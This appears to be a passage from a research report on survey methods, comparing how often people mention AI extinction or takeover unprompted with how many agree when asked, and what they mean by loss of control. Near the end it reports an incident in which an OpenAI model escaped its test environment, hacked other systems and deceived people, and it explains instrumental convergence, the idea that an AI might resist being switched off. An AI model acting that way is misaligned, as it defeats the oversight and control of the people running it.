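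For American adults, a comparison of two surveys from June 2025 provides better evidence. Pew's open-ended answers imply that 5% to 9% of adults would have mentioned AI taking over. Two weeks later, YouGov found that 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race. Both samples represent roughly the same population. The questions still differ somewhat, since a takeover need not kill anyone, and Pew asked people to explain a rating rather than say what worried them.

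| Pair | Mentions | Agreement | Same population | Same date | Same subject | Same base | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude users and the Quinnipiac University Poll | 6.7% | 73% | No | No | Partly | Yes | 66 |
| Harvard students, in Hirabayashi and colleagues | 3–7% | 40% | Yes | Yes | Partly | After conversion | 33–37 |
| Claude users and the American public, in Anthropic | 6.7% | 25–50% | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | 18–43 |
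| AI researchers, in UCL's survey and Grace and colleagues | 3–12% | 38–51% | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | 26–48 |
| American adults, in Pew's survey and YouGov | 5–9% | 43% | Yes | Yes | Partly | After conversion | 34–38 |

The two pairs that match best, the Harvard students and the American adults, both give a gap of about 35 points, roughly half of the original 66. The similarity means little, since students answering a question about global priorities have little in common with the general public. But these two quite different comparisons both leave a substantial gap that differences in population, date or base can't explain. The questions in every pair still match only loosely in subject.

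The other half of the original gap comes mostly from the choice of poll. Switching from Quinnipiac's question to YouGov's in September 2026 lowers the agreement rate from 73% to about 50%, on the rough estimate above. Using June 2025 instead lowers it by about another 7 points. Replacing Claude users with American adults makes little difference to how often people mention extinction.

Ratios are less stable than differences because they depend heavily on the smaller percentage. Among the Harvard students, agreement was six times as common as mentions if mentions are counted as a share of the 134 answers, and 12 times as common if they are counted as a share of all 273 students. The difference is around 35 points either way. Because the gap can look dramatic as a ratio and modest as a difference, it's best to print the two percentages.

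The gap also depends on how much concern a person must express to be counted. The 43% in June 2025 consisted of 16% who were very concerned and 27% who were "somewhat concerned". Someone who brings up a takeover without a prompt probably feels more strongly about it than the average person who ticks "somewhat". If the 16% is the fairer comparison, the gap for American adults shrinks to between 7 and 11 points. Neither cutoff is correct in itself, but a writer who reports the larger gap should mention that most people who agreed chose the milder answer.

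### The same gap for other worries

Most worries come up less often when people have to think of them unaided, so the best test of whether extinction is unusual is to compare it with other worries in the same surveys. The next table does this for Harvard students, Anthropic's two studies, and American adults. The figures for American adults come from Pew's open-ended answers from June 2025 and YouGov's closed-ended questions from spring 2026. The last column divides agreement by mentions.

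| Group | Worry | Mentions | Agreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard students | Job loss (own career plans in the closed-ended question) | 33% | 45% | 1.4 |
| Harvard students | Inequality | 8% | 50% | 6 |
| Harvard students | Extinction | 7% | 40% | 6 |
| Claude users and Americans | Job loss | 22% | 64% | 3 |
| Claude users and Americans | Losing the ability to think | 16% | 56% | 3 |
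| Claude users and Americans | Misinformation | 14% | 52% | 4 |
| Claude users and Americans | Existential risk, or AI going rogue | 7% | 25–50% | 4–7 |
| American adults | Job loss | 5–9% | 76% | 8–15 |
| American adults | AI taking over, or ending the human race | 5–9% | 45% | 5–9 |

The drop from agreement in closed questions to mentions in open ones isn't unusually large for extinction. At Harvard, concern about inequality fell by as large a factor, even though the questionnaire had named both dangers shortly before the open-ended question. Among American adults, the drop was larger for job loss than for a takeover. Extinction may have dropped more than the other worries in Anthropic's studies, but this is uncertain because the percentage for AI going rogue is missing. These comparisons have the same flaws as the pairs of results they come from, and Pew's questionnaire may have led people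 to mention subjects other than jobs.

The gap between mentions and agreement does not by itself show that people fear extinction only when a pollster brings it up. Inequality and, in the national surveys, unemployment show a similar gap, and hardly anyone believes that Americans worry about their jobs only when asked.

Answers to both open-ended and closed-ended questions also show that extinction is far from people's greatest worry about AI. In its spring 2026 survey, YouGov asked about 15 other possible effects of AI, with each person rating a random 10 of them. The share of people who were concerned ranged from 65% for AI reinforcing society's biases to 81% for deepfakes and for the loss of privacy, compared with 45% for the end of the human race. Existential risk also came last in Anthropic's interviews.

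## Why people agree with a worry they did not mention

In June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 5% to 9% would have mentioned AI taking over when Pew asked for their main reason for calling AI risky. Researchers have found similar gaps on other subjects for decades and have suggested several explanations, most of which are consistent with people answering sincerely. The simplest is that people have many worries and mention only a few, which could account for most of the gap.

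### Experiments on other subjects

In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran some of the best-known experiments on open-ended and closed-ended questions. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes one about work. Some respondents said in their own words what they would most prefer in a job, while others chose from five options on a card.

| What people most prefer in a job | Chose it from the card | Gave the nearest answer unaided |
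|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, or liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

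People were nearly ten times as likely to choose advancement from the card's list of answers as to mention it themselves, a larger ratio than most of those for extinction. But the card made no difference to how often people chose pay or job security, so listing an answer doesn't always make people more likely to give it.

Schuman and Presser suspected that they had written a poor list. They wrote a new one based on answers to the open-ended version and ran the experiment twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the two formats still gave different percentages for the options they shared.

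In 1987, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested a list of national problems that people rarely volunteered. When respondents saw the list, a majority chose one of those problems as the most important facing the country. Pew's 2008 election survey, described earlier, showed a milder version of this effect. The economy and every other issue on the list did at least slightly better than in the open-ended version.

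All these experiments asked people to choose one answer, so answers on the list took support from those left off it. Polls about AI usually ask people to rate each worry separately. Someone can say they are concerned about extinction, deepfakes and unemployment without ranking them, so agreement can be high for every worry.

### Recalling an idea and recognizing it

People recognize an idea more easily than they think of it unaided. If this explains why more people agree with a worry about extinction than mention it themselves, the gap should be smaller for worries they encounter every day.

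The British surveys on causes of extinction fit this prediction, since people were nearly twice as likely to pick AI from a list as to name it. The American surveys fit it less well, because concern about job loss was 8 to 15 times as common as mentions of it, while concern about AI taking over or ending the human race was only 5 to 9 times as common as mentions of that. Hardly anyone needs a reminder that AI might take jobs, so difficulty recalling worries can't be the main reason for the gap in those surveys.

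People seem to know more about politics when they can choose answers from a list. *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* reports an experiment on why this happens. The number and difficulty of the options mattered more than whether the question was open or closed. A question about how concerned someone is that AI will end the human race is very easy to answer, because the pollster supplies the idea and the respondent only has to choose a degree of concern.

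Prompts can also produce false positives. Kalton and Schuman describe how media researchers show people a list of newspapers or programs to help them remember what they read or watched. People then report more, but part of the increase may come from things they read or watched before the period in question. A question about extinction could similarly remind someone of a real worry or lead them to report one they have never had.

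### Showing people 16 worries

If a prompt mainly reminds people of something they already worry about, a short description should work about as well as a long one. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a test of this that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Its researchers recruited 403 Americans through Positly, an online recruitment platform, and showed them 16 worries about AI, one at a time, in random order. Participants rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

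Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Job loss was fourth, giving up more and more control to AI was seventh, and superintelligence was 13th. The study defined superintelligence as AI that far surpasses people in every area and gains the power to shape civilization, perhaps harmfully. Superintelligence still averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Most worries below the top three scored too closely to rank reliably, so superintelligence may not belong below worries such as bias or inequality. AI suffering ranked last and was the only worry with an average below 2.

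A random half of the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each worry. The others also read a longer description with examples, which for superintelligence included the end of all life on Earth. Average concern across the 16 worries was only 0.14 points higher in the second group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the idea that people mostly recognize these worries and don't need to be persuaded. But Travis M. also suggests that participants may already have been too concerned for more information to make much difference.

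We don't know whether seeing the list of 16 worries made people more worried about AI in general. Participants rated their overall concern before and after seeing the list, but Travis M. doesn't report how those ratings changed, either in the study or in the shorter *What's scaring people about AI?* Comparing the short and long descriptions can't answer the question, since everyone saw all 16 worries.

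### Many worries and few answers

A simple model shows how large a gap would appear if everyone were honest and remembered all their worries. Suppose that 46% of people are concerned about extinction, as YouGov found in April 2023, and that each of them has eight worries about AI. If they each name 2.3 of those worries at random, the average number in Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, about 29% of them would mention extinction (2.3/8). That would be 13% of all respondents (0.46 × 2.3/8).

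That leaves a gap of 33 points, almost as large as the gap of about 35 points in the best-matched surveys. In general, m = pk/n, where m is the share of people who mention a worry, p is the share who have it, k is the number of worries each person names, and n is the number each person has.

A reasonable guess is that the average person has eight worries about AI. Adding up the shares of people who have each worry gives the average number per person. In Anthropic's survey of the American public, 64%, 56% and 52% were worried about the three most common of 20 harms, and between 25% and 50% were worried about each of the others. The average person was therefore worried about 6 to 10 of the harms. YouGov's spring 2026 figures imply a higher average, 10 to 13 of the 16 effects it asked about. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents were at least somewhat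 concerned about misinformation, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias, an average of about two and a half of these three concerns per person.

The next table tests the model on surveys discussed earlier, assuming eight worries per person in each.

| Group and worry | Share concerned or in agreement | Worries named per person | Predicted mentions | Actual mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude users, job loss | 64% | 2.3 | 18% | 22% |
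| Claude users, losing the ability to think | 56% | 2.3 | 16% | 16% |
| Claude users, misinformation | 52% | 2.3 | 15% | 14% |
| Claude users, existential risk | 25–50% | 2.3 | 7–14% | 7% |
| American adults, AI taking over | 43% | 1.4 | 8% | 5–9% |
| Harvard students, extinction | 40% | 1 | 5% | 3–7% |

The predictions are surprisingly accurate for such a crude model. Some of that must be luck, because the agreement rates in the first four rows come from the general public, not Claude users. The 43% in the fifth row is for AI ending the human race, which isn't quite the same as AI taking over. Still, for American adults and Harvard students, limited answers alone could produce roughly the observed number of mentions.

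The results for Claude users are open to more explanations. If 46% of them were concerned about extinction, the model would predict that 13% would mention it, about twice the 6.7% who did. The 6.7% alone can't distinguish between several explanations. People who have this worry could be about half as likely to name it as they are to name any one of their other worries, only 23% could have the worry, or each person could have 16 worries instead of eight.

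The assumption that people name their worries at random matters most. In practice, they probably name their strongest worries first. In June 2025, 16% of Americans were very concerned about AI ending the human race. If only this group ever mentioned extinction, and they named 2.3 of eight worries at random, the model would predict mentions by about 5% of Americans. If they nearly always named extinction first, the share could approach 16%.

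The model also assumes that people concerned about extinction have no more worries than anyone else. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who were more concerned about one danger tended to be more concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. If people concerned about extinction have 12 worries each instead of 8, the prediction falls from 13% to 9%.

Finally, the model doesn't explain why people name so few worries. Pew's answer box had no length limit, and two-thirds of the Germans who named an AI issue gave only one, although they had room for three. People probably wrote so little because writing more takes effort.

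People skip open-ended questions more often than closed-ended ones, both online and by phone, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. Effort may affect answers even when people are given a list. Pew Research Center (2019) gave 4,581 Americans a list of bad experiences. It asked half of them to tick every one that had happened to them or their close family, and the other half to answer yes or no to each. The two methods sometimes gave very different estimates. Pew now generally avoids tick-all lists because it considers the yes-or-no version more accurate.

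Lack of effort probably explains only part of why people don't mention worries they agree with. Kalton and Schuman report that in a health survey, people gave about a fifth more items in answer to open-ended questions when interviewers gave them detailed instructions and feedback and asked them to sign a promise to answer carefully. A similar increase would raise the 2.3 worries in the model to about 2.8 and mentions of extinction from 13% to 16%, and most people who were concerned about extinction still wouldn't mention it.

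### Worries that feel close

Some people may take "What worries you?" as a question about their own lives. If so, asking about society or the distant future should bring more mentions of extinction. In the experiment by Yeager and colleagues, a change of this kind raised mentions of the environment from 1% to 25%.

Travis M. reports that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% for its effects on their own lives. Some 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were the reverse. A question that people interpret as being about their own lives could therefore miss many of their worries about AI.

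Asking about AI's risks to society doesn't seem to be enough to make many people mention extinction. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 9% of those who rated these risks high gave AI taking over as a reason. Asking about the distant future, which Pew didn't do, might make more difference.

People may also think of a worry as something they feel rather than a danger they believe in. Fiske describes preliminary evidence about people who thought nuclear war was quite possible but impossible to prevent. They concentrated on doing good in the meantime and reported little anxiety. Someone who thinks this way about AI could say that extinction is fairly likely and honestly leave it out when asked about their worries. This can't explain why people say they are *concerned* about extinction but don't mention it, unless they use "concerned" for a danger they take seriously and "worried" for one that makes them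 anxious.

### Sounding silly

A person might think of extinction but give a safer answer because talk of killer robots sounds foolish. The political scientist Berinsky argues that some people decline to answer survey questions when their opinions might make them look bad. People who fear sounding silly should therefore skip the question more often and mention extinction less often, especially when they have to answer an interviewer aloud.

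Pew Research Center notes that people are more likely to adjust their answers to look good when an interviewer is present. Nearly everyone in its 2025 survey answered online, without an interviewer, yet mentions of AI taking over were still uncommon. Some people may have left the question blank out of embarrassment, but that can't explain much of the gap. Even if all 16% who gave no answer feared a takeover, the share with that fear would rise from 9% to 25% of people who rated AI's risks high, or about 14% of all adults.

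That calculation leaves out people who thought of a takeover but wrote "misinformation" instead. Researchers can't count these substitutes the way they can count blank answers, because a substitute looks like any other answer. This makes the explanation hard to rule out with existing data.

Putting extinction on a list could make it seem more respectable, because the pollster seems to consider it a sensible answer. But few Britons chose AI from YouGov's list until 2023, when well-known scientists signed a public statement about the danger. Their support may have made the idea more respectable, but the news coverage would also have made it easier to remember.

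### Agreeing too easily

Closed-ended questions can overstate people's concern. The explanations so far mostly depend on the assumption that these questions measure concern accurately and that open-ended questions miss some of it.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Schuman and Presser tested this with two opposite statements: that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the reverse. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed with the first, but only 43.2% disagreed with the second. Without a tendency to agree, the two figures should have been the same. If the tendency was equally strong for both statements, it raised agreement with each by about 8 points.

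An effect of that size would explain about a quarter of a 35-point gap. It applies most directly to the Harvard survey and the Rethink Priorities poll, which asked whether people agreed with a statement about extinction. YouGov and Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, which doesn't invite agreement in quite the same way. A general habit of agreeing also wouldn't explain why far fewer people in YouGov's spring 2026 survey were concerned about the end of the human race than about any other effect of AI.

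People may also form an opinion only when the pollster asks for one. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion on political issues and answer more or less at random. John Zaller later proposed that most people have conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On Zaller's account, a question about extinction can bring a frightening thought to mind, and the answer is sincere even if the person would have answered differently the day before.

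Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that almost nobody would have known about. About 30% of respondents gave an opinion anyway, but this fell to 10% or less when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer. In other experiments, asking people first whether they had an opinion raised the share who said they had none by about 20 to 25 percentage points. The balance of opinion among those who gave one usually stayed about the same.

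In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, only about 2% of respondents had no opinion on whether AI could threaten human survival. If a preliminary question had moved another 20% to 25% of people into that group, and the split of opinion among the rest had stayed the same, the share concerned would have fallen from 73% to between 54% and 58%, which is still a majority. YouGov already offers "not sure" as an answer, so such a question would probably lower its figures less.

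The public's views on nuclear weapons give another reason for caution. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, notes that support for using them is easy to change in survey experiments, and argues that the public thinks and knows little about the subject. The public probably thinks and knows little about extinction from AI too.

The fairly steady results in YouGov's polls before September 2026 don't show that individuals have firm opinions, because the national percentage would stay much the same even if many people answered at random. Researchers would have to ask the same people again a few weeks later to see how many had changed their answers.

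### Whether people mention what matters most

Geer's experiment, described earlier, suggests that people's answers to open-ended questions mostly reflect what is important to them, not just what happens to be on their minds. His results support taking a mention of extinction seriously.

They don't show that people mention everything important to them. In the model above, people name only worries they really have, but they leave out nearly six of their eight worries.

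The worries people mention unprompted may still be a better guide to what they will act on than the worries they agree with when asked. Repass found that the issues voters named in their own words were a major part of how they chose a candidate, while their answers to closed-ended questions about issues didn't correlate with their votes. If the same applies to AI, the small group who bring up extinction may be more likely to vote on it than the much larger group who say they are concerned when asked.

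Schuman and Presser were less convinced that open-ended questions are better, because in some of their experiments the closed-ended version seemed to classify people more accurately. Effortmark's *Book review* quotes their warning that the wording of an open-ended question "can constrain responses in unintended ways". For example, asking for the "main reason" behind a rating of AI's risks encourages people to leave out their other reasons.

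People who explain an answer may also be justifying it after the fact. *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?* (Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel, 2020) compared the reasons given by Germans who did not intend to vote in the 2013 election with those given by others who said afterward that they hadn't voted. Before the election, 30.4% blamed the selfishness of politicians and parties, compared with 10.5% afterward. The share who cited circumstances such as illness or lack of time rose from 10.0% to 26.5%. These shifts may be partly because the samples were different and people can't usually foresee illness, but some people may also have chosen a reason that sounded better than the real one.

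Silber and colleagues nevertheless found that the reasons people gave were related to their answers to closed-ended questions, and that this relationship was stronger after the election than before it. This suggests that people explain what they have done better than what they might do. Pew's question about AI resembles the one asked before the election, because it asked people to explain a rating of risks that mostly lie in the future. Some answers may therefore be plausible reasons people thought of on the spot rather than the worries that led to their rating.

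### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single survey could test most of these explanations. It would start with the split-ballot experiment proposed earlier, in which a random half of the sample gets the open-ended question about AI and the other half gets the closed-ended one about extinction. The first group would then answer the closed-ended question too. If people in that group said they were concerned about extinction but hadn't mentioned it in their open-ended answer, researchers would ask whether they had thought of it and, if so, why they had left it out.

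Suppose 1,500 people got the open-ended question first, 7% mentioned extinction, and 46% later said they were concerned about it, including everyone who had mentioned it. The follow-up question would then go to the people who were concerned but hadn't mentioned extinction, about 585 in all. That is enough people to estimate, to within about 4 percentage points, the share who hadn't thought of it.

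The German election study suggests that people may invent a reason for leaving something out, which is a weakness in this plan. Researchers could get stronger evidence by also giving different versions of the survey to randomly assigned groups and comparing the results.

| Explanation | What to change for a random group | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall is hard | Show a list of worries, then remove it before the open-ended question | More mentions of extinction, with little change for job loss |
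| People name only a few worries | Ask for five worries instead of one | Mentions of extinction rise roughly in line with the number of worries named |
| People make little effort | Ask them to promise to answer carefully | People name more worries of every kind |
| Worries must feel close | Ask about society over the next 50 years | More mentions of extinction and fewer of everyday problems |
| Extinction sounds silly | Have an interviewer ask the question aloud | Fewer mentions of extinction than in private, typed answers |
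| A list makes it respectable | Say that no worry is too strange or unlikely to mention | More mentions of extinction, with little change for job loss |
| People tend to agree | Reverse the closed-ended statement | Many people agree with both versions |
| People form opinions on the spot | Ask first whether they have thought about the subject, and repeat the survey a month later | Fewer people report concern, and many change their answers |

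Existing studies cover parts of this design. The Harvard students answered both kinds of question, but the one about extinction came first. The Clearer Thinking study measured general concern before and after showing people a list of worries, but didn't ask them to name their own. Rethink Priorities proposed asking people to rate a list of possible causes of extinction, to see whether the political differences in its British survey would remain. It had hoped to include the open-ended question in a larger survey, but decided collecting the written answers would take too much time and money.

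## What people mean by loss of control, takeover and extinction

When people say in their own words that they fear losing control to AI, many mean weak laws, powerful companies or their own growing dependence on the technology. Some describe machines turning on humanity. Those who explain how that would happen usually give one part of AI safety researchers' argument, such as machines becoming smarter than people, and leave out why a smarter machine would harm us.

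### The same words for different worries

As noted earlier, Pew Research Center printed an answer about slow regulation under the theme of human control. Other people who fear a loss of control mean that the wrong humans will be in charge. In March 2026, Independent Center, an American group that campaigns for independent voters, asked 15 of them about AI. The group's *Independent Voters Are Telling Us the Truth About AI* lists two of their remarks under "loss of control". Rochel, from New York, feared that "we will no longer be able to control it", then added that "the elites" would be running it. Only Daquan, from Michigan, described AI itself in control, imagining it becoming more emotionally intelligent than people until "It just has us."

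Anthropic separated these worries when it sorted its interviews with Claude users. Its code for autonomy and agency covers AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and people having to use AI against their will. This code applied to 21.9% of users, about three times the 6.7% who raised existential risk. The sample answers for both codes express a fear of losing control to AI. For autonomy, a student in Japan felt that Claude was "drawing the line" and that even the student's own words no longer sounded like their own opinion, though the student could regain some control by turning away from Claude. For existential risk, a software engineer said, "If you build superintelligence without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up."

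YouGov grouped such worries under "safety and catastrophic risk", a theme that includes loss of human control, military use and existential risk. In April 2026, its AI interviewer asked 1,263 British adults, who had chosen to take part, what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, and 26% raised the theme. That is about four times Anthropic's figure for existential risk, but the theme is much broader, and YouGov doesn't say how many people mentioned extinction. The interviewer could ask up to 12 questions, and people who raised the theme mentioned it six times on average. Some of those mentions were probably replies to follow-up questions about it.

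Even people who compare AI with nuclear weapons may not mean extinction. One man in Scotland told YouGov that AI was potentially as destructive as nuclear weapons, but he complained that it was "too powerful to be in the hands of a wealthy few". YouGov printed his answer under regulation and corporate power.

"Taking over" is just as ambiguous. Thomas, another of the independent voters, hoped that AI wouldn't "take over every job". To illustrate the erosion of human abilities, Pew used the answer of the schoolteacher it quotes on children's curiosity, who listed human traits that "AI is slowly taking over from us". In August 2025, the research company Sago helped run a focus group of 11 voters in Georgia who had switched from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. One said, "I'm worried it'll take over the world. Kill jobs." A search for "take over" and "taking over" would find all three answers, though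 only the last might be about a takeover.

Governments use "loss of control" more narrowly. When asked in Parliament how his department defined the term, a British minister referred to AI models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways" (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). An AI system that did exactly what its billionaire owner wanted would be under control in that sense, but Rochel would still say we had lost control of it.

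### How people expect it to happen

People who name takeover or extinction often don't say what would cause it. One of the Georgia voters said, "It destroys humanity," and the published answer contains no explanation.

When people give a cause, they often point to AI's intelligence. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey in eight countries, quotes one answer about "AI getting smart enough to take over and control us". A software engineer in South Korea told Anthropic that humanity "has never dealt with something smarter than itself". Researchers also start from intelligence, but they need to explain why a very capable system would act against people. A common explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things as means to those goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without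 being switched off, so a system might resist people without hating them.

Hardly any of the published answers include that step, but many experts don't know it either. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. At least 57% therefore agreed without having heard of it, so it would be unfair to dismiss a member of the public's fear for lacking the full argument.

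Some people think the danger begins when machines become conscious. A Georgia voter, for example, worried about AI "becoming overly sentient". This view is the furthest from the researchers' argument, because a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything, as a chess program does. In a speech on national security quoted by the House of Lords Library, the speaker similarly said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but could still cause it.

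Other people expect humans to do the damage. One British man told YouGov that he foresaw "greed, war, market corruption and collapse in society". Another British respondent told Anthropic that now "a human has to sit and decide to harm someone else", and that taking this decision away would let people do more harm and sleep better. Researchers make very similar arguments about autonomous weapons and about terrorists using AI. Anthropic coded such worries as malicious use, together with scams and hacking, so the code covers both possible causes of extinction and lesser harms such as stolen passwords.

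People can fear the end of humanity without caring much about a particular route to it. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans to imagine looking back from ten years in the future and choose, from pairs of aims, which one they wished "we spent the money on". The 40 aims came from interviews with well-known people in AI. "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" ranked 6th, but "Avoid using AI to develop novel pathogens" ranked 34th. Each aim came up about 165 times, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. An engineered pandemic is one of the main ways researchers think AI could help kill everyone. Participants may not have made that connection, or may not have known what a novel pathogen was.

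Before participants saw these aims, they wrote down their own fears, most commonly about lost jobs, irresponsible use and misinformation. Moreira and colleagues' summary that the public "fears AI getting out of control" therefore fits the votes better than the written answers.

The last common story is slow dependence, which may be the closest match to an argument researchers make. In a British focus group described in *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), a parent called Kirstie said that companies would make ordinary people reliant on AI and that "when we're dependent, they'll cut corners" to avoid paying salaries. Some researchers warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over work and decisions one sensible step at a time until they can't take them back. Neither version involves a rogue machine, but in Kirstie's the owners of the technology end up with the power, while the researchers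 worry that even the owners could lose theirs. Coders will usually put an answer like Kirstie's under dependence or jobs.

### Robots, films and a real incident

Some British people described AI as frightening several years before ChatGPT. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 adults in the United Kingdom and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots. About 8% expressed anxiety, although the question didn't ask how they felt, and 36 people wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". One person worried that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over".

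The survey then showed everyone eight possible futures, including one in which AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Some 44% had heard this idea before, 45% were concerned about it, and 30% thought it likely, compared with 16% who thought it unlikely. Slightly more people, 51%, were concerned about relying too much on machines and being replaced by them. So the idea of powerful machines was familiar and worrying to many people who hadn't brought it up. But the open-ended question asked for a description, so we can infer little from the gap about which worries came to mind first.

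Only 14 people in the 2019 study mentioned fiction, most often the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*. Stone asked 2,911 British adults a similar question in December 2025, adding "what it might mean for us all", and classed 10.8% of the answers as "mythical". That category covers anything supernatural, futuristic or beyond human control. It includes "You're playing with fire. Terminator." but also "It is not sentient. Yet." The 10.8% therefore doesn't show that people mention film plots more often than they did in the 2019 study.

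Stone also argues that the public sees AI first as a question of power, based partly on the 7.5% of answers that used language about power and hierarchy. But the sample answer for that code compares AI to "a digital assistant, or junior helper", which doesn't express fear of anyone. The focus groups are better evidence for this claim, since people in all five said that the rich would benefit at everyone else's expense.

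People sometimes mention a film without expecting its plot to come true. Independent Center's *What Does Main Street Really Think About AI?* reports that a man named Thomas used *Terminator* and *I, Robot* as shorthand, but the complaint it quotes is about fake videos of gorillas climbing buildings in Chicago.

Hearing about a real incident can make the film version of AI risk seem more plausible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of American focus groups, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions to a script about AI risk. In July, the script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked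 others and deceived people. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the warning of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering.

Participants in August also began to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but the new script had prompted them with references to science fiction and Hollywood. Engagious changed other parts of the script too, and was looking for messages that would build support for regulation, so the incident may have had less effect than the summary suggests. Still, an event could plausibly persuade people who have dismissed a warning, especially when they distrust the person giving it.

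### Why some people reject the risk

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults recruited through Prolific to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). For its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it coded only the answers of the 342 people who disagreed, and one answer could have several codes.

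| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 who disagreed | Share of all 1,101 |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| AI would stay under our control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |
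| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The 36% who put other priorities first make up 11% of the whole sample. The true share could be higher, because some people who agreed with the statement may also have thought other problems were more important. The sample also wasn't weighted to match the population.

The statement's wording probably made this reason more common, since many people objected to its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that something else mattered more (43% to 28%). Someone who puts climate change first may still think AI is quite dangerous, as several people said.

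Fewer than a quarter said that AI wouldn't cause extinction. More must have thought so, because the coders counted only explicit statements and left out remarks such as "AI is nothing to worry about". Some of these people had other fears about AI. One thought we were in much more danger from governments "using the tech on their own people".

The people who said "not yet" were judging the AI of 2023. One pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people treated AI's current limits as enough reason not to worry, without saying why those limits would last or why there would be time to react later. This objection has weakened the most, since AI agents now do work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Fewer people would probably rely on it in a new survey.

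People who thought AI would stay under control often said that it can only do what humans program it to do. One said they did not understand why a dangerous computer "cannot just be shut off". People who thought AI could not cause harm tended to say that it has no consciousness or emotions. They and the people who fear sentient machines both assume that a machine must have feelings before it becomes dangerous, and disagree only about whether it will ever have them.

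Experts are similarly divided over control. Field found that they cluster into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. So some experts, and not only beginners, believe that AI will do as it's told, although few of them would defend this by arguing that computers only follow their programming.

### Agency, trust and competence

Most fears about control come from a sense that somebody or something else will make the decisions. In the 2019 British study, 62% felt unable to influence how AI develops. One person wrote, "Who is going to ask me?", and another thought governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". Nearly all of the 15 American independents believed that people in power were making decisions about AI without ordinary people in mind. In Slingshot Strategies' spoken interviews, a few people said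 that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control of it.

These complaints mix distrust of motives with doubts about competence. The doubts about competence are closer to what worries AI safety researchers, who fear that even a well-meaning company could build a system it can't control. A greedy company might keep its AI under control and use it to make everyone else poorer. That could be very bad, but it's a different problem that better technical safety wouldn't solve.

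Some of these worries could count as existential even if nobody dies. "It just has us" might describe a permanent loss of human power. But the people quoted here rarely say how bad the loss would be or whether anyone could reverse it, and a coder shouldn't fill in those details for them. The voter who said that AI "destroys humanity" was clearly worried about catastrophe. Rochel and Kirstie were worried about who holds power. That is a serious fear about the future of society, but it isn't evidence that they expect machines to take over.

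Support for strict rules doesn't reveal which of these worries a person has. In the first round of the Engagious focus groups, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. One measure in the script was a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis.

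## What a low or rising count can and cannot show

A count of unprompted mentions measures attention, and repeating the count shows whether attention is growing. Researchers, campaigners and commentators have also used such counts to argue about whether the public's fear is genuine, what governments should work on, and how well people understand the danger. Those arguments depend on assumptions that a count can't establish, and some of the assumptions are doubtful.

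### A worry that pollsters create

One argument is that people who were really worried about extinction would say so when asked what worries them about AI. Few do, yet a large share say they are concerned once a pollster names the danger, so on this argument the pollster's question must have created the worry.

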